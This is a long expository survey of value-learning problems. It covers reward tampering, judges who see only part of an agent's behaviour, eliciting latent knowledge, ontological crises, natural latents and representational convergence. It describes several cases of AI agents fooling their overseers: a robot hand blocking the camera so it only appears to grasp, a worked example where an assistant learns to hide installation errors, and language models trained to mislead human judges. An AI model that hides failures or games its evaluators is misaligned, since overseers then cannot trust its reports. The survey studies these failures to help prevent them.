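Cohen and his co-authors discuss several possible solutions: agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, agents that avoid risk, and inverse reinforcement learning. They have concerns about each.

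### The apricot problem

Arbital's *Environmental goals* states the difficulty as a small formal problem. The designers want an apricot on a plate. At each time t, hidden variables E₁, …, Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a percept S, such as a camera image, which depends on these variables in a complicated way. It also receives a reward R and chooses an action A that affects the environment's next state.

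During training, the designers restrict the actions, for example by cutting off every number in the agent's output at 0.5. Under this restriction, only the variables E₁, …, Eₘ ever change. The rest stay at zero, and

R = E₁

so the agent gets a reward exactly when there is an apricot. Later the designers lift the restriction. The agent can now change the remaining variables, and some of their values bring a reward without an apricot, more easily than fetching one does. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to fetch an apricot but can trigger the reward directly at every step. If it has learned to pursue R, its reward goes up tenfold when the restriction ends, and the plate stays empty.

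A solution is a training method whose agent goes on pursuing E₁. Yudkowsky adds conditions to exclude solutions that work only in the toy problem. The agent has to use its wider range of actions to get apricots more effectively, so switching off its learning after training doesn't count. It also can't have a sensor that always shows the truth about the apricot, because it might then be pursuing only that sensor's reading. So at some point it must be able to put a screen in front of any of its sensors and still choose the apricot. The strawberry page adds that a good test should include a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes.

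One approach is to pick out E₁ as a cause of the data while the agent is passive and can't disturb the signals. Statisticians have methods for finding hidden causes, but the agent would also have to keep E₁ as its goal after it becomes able to interfere.

The other approach is to teach the agent not to tamper. Designers widen its range of actions several times, each time adding a new, easy way to get R without an apricot. A second signal, Q, marks each time the agent gets R in one of these ways. Then the designers switch Q off, widen the range again and see whether the agent still avoids new tricks. Yudkowsky considers this much closer to something engineers could try, but worries that the agent would learn only to avoid its own interference. He would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal to behave well when somebody else tampered with the reward button.

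### When judges see only part of what happened

An agent can fool a judge without understanding judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained on people's comparisons of video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training reinforced this behaviour because it strengthened whatever the judges preferred. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

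Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens in general. In their model, the judge sees only part of a history and forms a belief about the rest. Her comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the values she expects in place of the true ones. If the standard method learns from unlimited comparisons of this kind, and each history always looks the same to her, it gives a history s the value

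G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where O(s) is what the judge sees, B is how probable she then thinks each possible history s′ is, and G is its true value. The sum has the same form as the foresight value in the online shop, except that here the judge can be wrong about what has already happened.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can add a command to hide error messages. The judge sees only the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 10, not trying 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a failure with a hidden error −6. An empty log could mean that the assistant didn't try or that it hid a failure. If the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, its expected value to her is 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

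| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| installs normally | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, unless the judge thinks more than five in six empty logs come from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of this example, and the behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

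They call this deceptive inflation, because the judge overestimates the results more than she would with the best behaviour. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different fault, which they call overjustification. If she tends to read an empty log as a sign that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that nobody wants. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the judge is not actually the best, it must show at least one of the two faults.

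A learner that knew what the judge believes could correct for some of this. But a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely and their average value is 10, both could be worth 10, or a success without the hiding command could be worth 0 and a success with it could be worth 20. A learner that settles on the second pair of values has a reason to hide errors. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons of complete histories are enough to find the best plan, but their proof assumed that judges see those histories in full.

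Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it in three cases, once by luck. The simulated judge's beliefs were known exactly. Real people's beliefs differ, and hardly anyone has beliefs about the entire state of a computer.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* is mainly theoretical, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) has evidence from human judges. It compares language models trained on an imperfect reward with models rewarded for correct answers, in question answering and programming. With the imperfect reward, people's approval rose much more, and so did the rate at which they approved wrong answers. With the accurate reward, more answers were correct, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the model's explanations were often not convincing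 enough for people to be sure its answers were right.

This suggests that the misleading answers came mostly from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. However, the researchers needed questions with known answers to make the comparison, and a dataset of outcomes labelled by human judges has no separate answer key.

### Asking the agent what it knows

An agent may know about an error that its judges can't see, so they could try asking it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask how to train an AI to answer such questions truthfully. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A trained model, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they would rate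 highest. That plan might involve a fake diamond or a screen in front of the camera.

To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the fake or the screen. The designers therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. When a thief leaves a screen showing the diamond, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

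If the people who answered the training questions made any mistakes, the simulator fits their answers better than a model that answers truthfully, because it reproduces the mistakes. This is the same problem as the strawberry problem, and it arises even though nobody disputes what it means for a diamond to be in a room. It would remain even if the judges agreed on every question of value.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for methods that would produce the honest reporter. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One prize-winning proposal uses the example of a thief who puts up the screen faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Designers could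 therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence would then hardly change the predictor's internal state but would greatly change the world it describes, so honest answers would jump too.

ARC awarded prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had listed so far, so a prize didn't mean that the problem was solved. ARC wanted methods that work however the AI thinks, and it rejected a proposal if it could describe a single plausible AI that would defeat it. A counterexample therefore doesn't show that a method would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a method meeting ARC's standard exists at about 50%.

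Much of the later work looks for knowledge inside language models. Researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to answer wrongly in certain situations. Its own method trains a second personality within the model to report what the model knows. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, but describes questions that people can't check as the main challenge. Researchers score probes on questions whose answers they know, where a probe for truth would get the same score as a probe for what informed people believe.

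*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluators are. The hope is that a model trained with a range of evaluators will learn what an ideal evaluator would want, and act on that when in use. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, and the model might extrapolate to an evaluator who is merely harder to fool.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define when an agent reports its beliefs honestly. Their definition uses causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and the facts of its environment affect one another. They, too, call it natural for an agent to generalise towards answers that people would judge to be true. An impossibility result like this covers only methods that meet its formal assumptions, so it doesn't conflict with probes that have worked on particular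 models.

### Simpler or earlier causes

Yudkowsky suggests that the learner look for a simple, direct relation between the scene and the label, and reject rules that involve User2 or the button as too complicated or too late in the causal chain. This is plausible for strawberries, because a strawberry is much simpler to describe than a person's psychology.

ARC's report examined applying similar preferences to the reporter. A simulator needs a model of how a person reasons, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as fields and particles, the rule for counting the people in it may become more complicated than a model of a person. The report presents a penalty on computation as more promising, because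 a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed.

A preference for earlier causes has a different weakness. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still open. A reporter that prefers early information can answer "safe" then, so the preference favours the simulator. In the strawberry example, the farm comes earlier in the causal chain than the strawberry. "Comes from a strawberry farm" might fit most of the labels, but a box of leaves from the farm would also satisfy it.

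Yudkowsky also suggests letting the AI learn the concept of a strawberry and then forbidding the concept from becoming any more complicated. Without such a limit, a rule about the object's shape and colour could grow so detailed that it effectively describes what fools User2. The designers would have to set the limit high enough for the concept to exclude plastic strawberries, but low enough to leave no room for User2's mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks the problem may be solvable, perhaps with an algorithm that keeps everything it learns about User2 in a separate part of its model.

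These remedies work better for learning a concept like "strawberry" than for learning values. In the clinic, "the form is signed" is a much simpler rule than "the patient understood the treatment and agreed to it". A learner biased towards simple rules would learn the signature rule, and a strict limit on complexity might rule out the concept of consent altogether.

Lang and colleagues mention the more ordinary precaution of combining many easily made judgements with a few based on full observation. For example, an independent doctor could interview one patient in fifty. Her labels would contradict the signature rule whenever a patient had signed without understanding the form. This works unless the agent can influence the interviews, which would put the doctor in the same position as User3.

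## What happens to the labels when the agent's model of the world changes?

Even if the agent learns that "good" refers to the patient's recovery and not to a scan or a signature, the label can lose its referent later, when the agent finds a better way to describe the world. An advanced agent rates outcomes as its world model describes them, and it revises that model as it learns. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because each label belongs to a picture, which stays the same even if engineers replace the whole network.

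A world model's ontology is the kinds of objects and states it contains. When an agent replaces its ontology, it may face what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms, and its goal is no longer defined. To recover, the agent has to find whatever in the new model its goal was about, a task researchers call ontology identification.

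### Diamonds without carbon atoms

The usual example is the goal of making diamond, which programmers can measure by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* uses this measure and assumes the agent has unlimited computing power. If designers still can't specify the goal, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle.

Soares imagines programmers who look inside the agent's atomic model and write a tool that finds the atoms, so that the agent can use the programmers' labels. Later the agent develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. The tool finds no carbon in this model, so every outcome gets a rating of zero.

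The agent doesn't stop acting, because it still gives a small probability to universes in which carbon atoms are fundamental. Say that probability is one in a million. An ordinary diamond factory would produce 1,000 units of diamond if the nuclear model is right, and nothing in a universe with fundamental carbon. A bizarre second plan would produce nothing if the nuclear model is right, and one unit in the other universe. The agent values them at

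factory: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0
bizarre plan: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

and chooses the bizarre plan. The factory's 1,000 units appear nowhere in the calculation, because the tool can't see them.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers how such a universe might look to an agent that can only form hypotheses about classical atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, the agent would have to suppose that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer, and nobody knows what behaviour would follow.

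Unlike Soares's tool, a trained scorer might keep producing numbers for states in the new format, much as the ETHICS model rated random strings of letters. The agent's choices would then look purposeful, even though the ratings no longer had anything to do with diamond.

Arbital distinguishes two difficulties. The first, unknown substrate, is that programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but physicists may one day find something more fundamental than quarks. The second, unknown representation, is that programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model, which could store it in any format. If the agent learns its own model, even a correct and final theory of physics would solve only the first difficulty.

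Unknown representation will probably cause trouble long before new physics does, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. Existing systems show this on a small scale. If engineers retrained the network that compresses images for Dreamer, the critic would be rating codes whose meanings had changed, even though Minecraft was still the same.

### De Blanc's corridor

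People seem to adapt to new physics easily. Someone who learns about protons concludes that atoms with six protons are what she used to call carbon, and she still wants the same diamonds. Attaching a utility function to a new model in this way is called utility rebinding. De Blanc proposed a way to do it automatically.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models have the same possible actions and observations.

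The translation is a stochastic map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states that might correspond to it. The utility of a new state s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)

over old states o. A second map, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, goes from old states to new ones.

He wants a φ that depends only on the structure of the two models, whatever names the states have. If the models are nearly identical in structure, φ should nearly match them state for state. He therefore looks for maps that let each model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. This chain of steps is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and it should come close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the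 other direction, and the translated models should also predict the right observations. So the method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

which is zero if they are the same, and large if Q gives little probability to things that are likely under P. (The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the two terms with A, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

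In his test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and its best result after ten runs was

φ =
| | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
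|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old corridor match the ends of the new one, and the new middle place corresponds about equally to old places 2 and 3. In the old model, the goal "right end" has the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying them by φ gives the bottom row of φ, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. Most people would expect this, though de Blanc mentions that, less plausibly, the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

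De Blanc did not try other goals, but the same matrix can translate them. If the programmers had wanted the agent in the second place, the old utilities would have been (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying these by φ gives (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the middle place in the new model is worth about half as much as the second.

Whether the middle place should get about half credit depends on why the programmers wanted the agent in the second place. If they wanted it to reach a light switch one step from the left end, the middle place should be worth nothing. If they wanted it somewhere left of centre but away from the wall, half credit may be reasonable. Suppose the agent can either go to the middle place for certain or take a coin flip between the second place and the right end. It values the middle place at 0.503 and the coin flip at 0.5, so it chooses the middle place, where it can't reach the switch.

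The 0.503 measures how well the middle place fits the old model's predictions, but the method treats it as a measure of how good that place is. Nothing in the two models justifies this. The problem goes unnoticed for the goal "right end", because the agent can see the end and each model has exactly one place that fits. For "second place", the method uses a comparison of matrices to determine what the programmers wanted.

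The translation is also less accurate than it looks, because a four-place corridor can't reproduce everything that happens in a five-place one. If the agent steps right from the middle of the five places, the new model puts it in the fourth place for certain. Going through the old model and back gives the fourth place a probability of only about 36%, and the right end about 50%. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it is true of the ends, but the middle place returns to itself only 28% of the time.

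De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will find better ones. It would take too much computation for large models. The program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, so the best map from ten runs may not be the best possible. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the new model has continuous states or time steps of a different length. Moving from a model of atoms to one of quantum fields would require solving several of these problems at once.

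### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

A new model of physics can also raise questions that nobody could have asked in the old one, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. The atomic model had only one kind of carbon. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon, which usually has six of them, from carbon-14, which has eight but forms the same chemical bonds.

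Arbital defines a carbon atom as having six protons and any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts as carbon. The programmers in the example couldn't have written that definition, because they didn't know about neutrons. Their labels are equally consistent with including carbon-14 and excluding it, and so are any further labels they produce with the atomic model. The difference may not matter to a jeweller, but it should matter to someone who wants a diamond to last for ever, because carbon-14 decays into nitrogen.

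Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense that matters for how much people should care about it. Most people learned to value persons as wholes, but neuroscientists describe minds as collections of parts and abilities. Chimpanzees have some of these, such as empathy and planning, but not recursive language. Even if people knew every fact about chimpanzee brains, they would still have to decide which combinations of parts they care about. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions makes that decision, even if unintentionally.

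The same question could arise at the clinic. Suppose the nurse labelled patients as recovered when they had no visible tumour, and the agent later develops a model that tracks individual cancer cells. In some patients, a few cells remain but never grow. The old records contain no separate label for these patients because the nurse didn't know they were different.

Ontology identification therefore has a technical part and a values part. Arbital suggests separating them, for example by first asking how an agent could rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind. A method that solved this would let the agent recognize most diamond. The agent could then leave open whether carbon-14 counts as carbon instead of letting a formula decide.

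### Relearning from the old data

If a translated utility function is unreliable, the agent could learn a new one from the original data. V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm that is given its goal as a picture, which an encoder turns into a code. If engineers retrain the encoder, the old code becomes useless, but they can put the same picture through the new encoder. Soares suggests something similar for value learning. An agent already infers the causes of its observations, and it could use the same methods to infer what the labels were about. Whenever it found a better model, it would reinterpret the original observations and attach the labels again. He considers this promising but thinks formalising it will require new ideas.

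A commenter on Arbital's page goes further, arguing that the whole problem comes from the diamond example. It encourages people to specify a goal directly in terms of a fixed model, which was never likely to work. An agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust on their own. The commenter still sees a problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but finds the diamond example a strange way to approach it.

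This is a good objection to Soares's hard-coded tool, and an agent that learns from labels is much less likely to lose its goal entirely. But the agent can relearn only if it has observations to go back to. A photograph can supply them, while a simulated arrangement of atoms labelled with a count is defined only in terms of the atomic model. Relearning can also produce a different rule from the same data. A learner that favours simple rules favours those that are simple in its current model, so a rule that took a page to express in the old ontology may take one line in the new one and replace the rule the agent had learned.

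One way to limit such changes is to keep the terms people use while the details beneath them change. An engineer models an aeroplane in terms of wings when she calculates lift, and in terms of atoms only when she studies corrosion. If an agent's model had several levels like this, a discovery about quarks would not have to change its concept of a wing. Soares and Arbital both describe multi-level models as likely to be important here, but according to Arbital there was no known formal account of how to reason with them, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

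Arbital also discusses restricting the agent to models that people can read. Designers would search the categories in the agent's learned model for one that fits a description of carbon, such as a thing that bonds to four others like it in a tetrahedron. They could repeat the search after each update. This works only if the agent's best explanation of the world has a category for carbon. The agent could also ask its programmers whenever a match was unclear, but it would first have to find them, and the original problem would return if its definition of a programmer mentioned carbon atoms.

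### The pointers problem

The people who supply the labels also have models of the world, which may differ from the agent's from the start. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are things people infer but don't observe directly. For example, a person's eyes receive light, and the person infers from it that there is a tree or that someone else is happy.

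Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. Her wish is clear within her own model of the world, but if there are no ghosts, it is undefined outside that model. Nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate it, so an AI trying to help her would have no way to fulfil it.

If an AI plans with the person's model, its predictions will therefore be wrong wherever hers are, but its own, better model may not contain the things she values. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and what "correspond" should mean. Wentworth thinks the conceptual difficulty is more in the pointers than in the values.

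Asking people to rank plans instead of outcomes does not avoid this problem. People can't predict everything a plan will cause, and the plan itself may not fit into their model of the world. A physician working before modern biology could not have ranked two proposals for genetic engineering, however good her judgement about patients.

De Blanc's method assumes that somebody has written down both models, which nobody has done for a human judge. The agent sees only her labels and behaviour, so it has to guess her ontology along with her values. The same label could mean that she values recovery but has a crude idea of what it involves, or that she values something as crude as "no visible tumour".

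Ghosts are an extreme case, though, and Wentworth contrasts them with trees. Trees occur in many places, and an observer who examines one learns something about the others. An alien that thinks very differently from us would have a reason to notice trees, because the concept would help it make predictions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that learn models of the same environment and ask when one can be sure that its concept is available in the other's model. Suppose a doctor and an AI have two samples, X₁ and X₂, from different parts of a tumour, and their models give the same probabilities for what the samples will show.

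Each model also has a latent variable that explains whatever the samples have in common. Once its value is known, one sample provides no further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. The doctor's variable Λ is the type of tumour. The AI may use a different variable, such as a list of 10,000 molecular measurements, as long as it also mediates between the samples.

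The doctor can be certain that the tumour type is a function of the AI's variable, whatever that variable is, if and only if her own variable meets a second condition, redundancy. Either sample alone must be enough to work out the type:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

The "if" part holds because the AI's variable must account for all the information that the samples share. Each sample reveals the type, so the type is part of that shared information and the AI's variable must determine it. The "only if" part holds because the AI could use either sample as its latent variable, since X₁ alone explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and so does X₂. The AI's variable determines the doctor's concept under both choices only if each sample determines it.

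Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The more frequent side is nearly always the same in both batches, so seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more frequent in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing.

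Temperature is also close to a natural latent. Any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and distant portions have little else in common. This should reassure the owner of de Blanc's first agent, because if classical physics predicted two parts of the gas correctly, and the quantum model accounts for everything they share, then the quantum model determines the temperature, even if it contains no atoms.

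The theorem's guarantee covers only natural latents, which don't always exist. In the clinic, the two observations might be the signed form and a recording of the doctor's conversation with the patient. The recording may show whether she understood the treatment, but the form doesn't, so her understanding fails the redundancy condition. The AI's model may still contain it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A different pair of observations might work better, but someone would have to find it.

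The two agents must also make the same predictions about the chosen observations. They can disagree about everything else, which helps because an advanced agent will predict many things better than its judges. The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. As Wentworth and Lorell write, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Do trained networks converge?

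Whether real networks develop similar concepts is an empirical question. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by looking at which inputs each of them treats as similar. They take captioned pictures from Wikipedia and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they list its nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the share of neighbours that match. Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

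Agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high. If there are 1,024 items and each list contains ten neighbours, two unrelated representations would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from complete agreement.

They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks in general tend towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event, so that no information is lost. Certain learners then end up with the same measure of similarity, whichever sense they use:

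K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

This compares how often a and b occur close together with how often they would do so by chance.

Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues discuss the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which a picture can hardly convey. They found that longer captions improved the agreement between language and vision, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem. Consent is also hard to convey in a picture, so networks trained on pictures alone may never converge on it.

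*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Wide networks can score as similar by chance when there are few examples. Deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match looks better even if the networks have nothing in common. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the examples so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured the scores again.

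They repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure that considers all the examples together, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The networks increasingly agreed on which examples are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues present this as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

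The argument has continued since. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), published in October, shows that the correction can remove the overall trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers, so the stronger hypothesis remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between the measures is hard to interpret because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but also notes that the measures are inconsistent.

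Similar architecture may explain part of the agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The trained models agreed mostly in how they processed their inputs, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that trained models share a representation of what they read but not the computation that turns it into an answer. An agent that rates outcomes would need at least some of that computation.

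The agreement about neighbours is the most useful finding for labels. If a case that a judge called harmful has much the same neighbours in the old and new networks, engineers can transfer the label and expect it to cover similar cases. This would help with unknown representation, because nobody would have to read the new network's format to find the right region. It would help less with an unusual plan that has no close neighbours among the labelled cases. To rate such a plan by its similarity to them, the agent would need the larger distances, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

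Most of these experiments compare networks that process existing pictures and text. A value learner would also predict the results of its actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) begins to test models that make such predictions, and describes convergence among them as largely unexplored. The networks would also have to converge with people, who supply the labels. If every AI system used the same concepts and people used others, the pointers problem would be just as hard. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks resemble brains in some ways, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further predictions from the hypothesis, such as that larger models should match brain data better.

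Philosophers have raised a more basic objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but sees no good reason to think they are approaching an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone can't establish what a representation is about, because two networks may have picked up the same spurious correlation. In the clinic, patients who agree to a treatment nearly always sign the form, so two networks could group the same records together even if one had learned about consent and the other only about signatures.

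Even complete convergence would not settle whether the old labels refer to consent, a signature or a nurse's approval, since both networks might have matching concepts of all three. Similarly, all good models of physics may come to distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon in the same way, while jewellers and people who want their diamonds to last for ever still disagree about whether diamonds made of it count.

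## Why can correct labels still teach the wrong thing, and can the agent ask?

Suppose the clinic has solved all of these problems, so that every label is correct, the agent knows what each label refers to, and its world model has stopped changing. The agent can still learn the wrong rule if the labelled cases include none where that rule and the right one give different answers.

A hypothetical file of 10,000 treatments records five yes-or-no features for each one: the tumour is gone, the patient agreed to the treatment, she says she is happy, she was home by day 30, and the treatment took place in the clinic's new building. By coincidence, all five are yes for half of the treatments and all five are no for the other half. The judges labelled the first half good and the second half bad.

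The rule "good if the tumour is gone" fits every label. So do the four other rules that use a single feature, including the one about the building. Five features allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 30 of them never appear in the file. There are 2³⁰ ways to label those 30, so more than a billion rules fit the file. The judges presumably had one of these in mind, such as "good if the tumour is gone and the patient agreed". Another 10,000 records of the same two kinds would not rule out any of the others. A label for each missing combination would leave only one rule, whereas the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues found remain even with unlimited data.

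Nobody could label all the missing combinations in a realistic case. As Yudkowsky calculates in *Magical Categories* (2008), a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures. The number of ways to sort them into two classes is 2 to the power of that number. The learner therefore has to rely on assumptions built into its design, called its inductive bias. Image classifiers work because their bias often suits the task, but neither their success nor the labels can show whether a learner's bias would suit human values.

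### Hibbard's smile recogniser

The best-known dispute about this concerns Hibbard's (2001) plan in *Super-intelligent Machines*. A fairly simple machine would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what it had learned into a much more intelligent machine as its innate values. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, and warned that if a machine maximised average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might raise that average. He wanted the intelligent machine to value each person as a mother values each of her children.

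Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, which would not confuse a molecule with a smile. Yudkowsky thinks this answers the wrong question. A capable machine can tell the two apart, but the training pictures don't determine whether the molecular face counts as a positive example. People reject it at once because they know why they wanted smiles.

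Soares describes the gap with three quantities: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how big they are on average, and how much moral worth they have on average. Nearly all human experience comes from a small region where such objects are about two metres tall and have the moral worth of a person. Photographs of weddings and funerals therefore vary in the first quantity but hardly in the other two. A rule that counts happy-looking figures and a rule that counts happy people give each photograph the same rating, but they disagree about a warehouse of a million smiling mechanical dolls, which the first rates at a million and the second at zero.

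One labelled picture of a doll would distinguish these two rules. Soares thinks the people assembling the data could easily leave it out, because it is too obvious to them that a doll's smile is worthless. He wonders how many other obvious things they would miss for the same reason.

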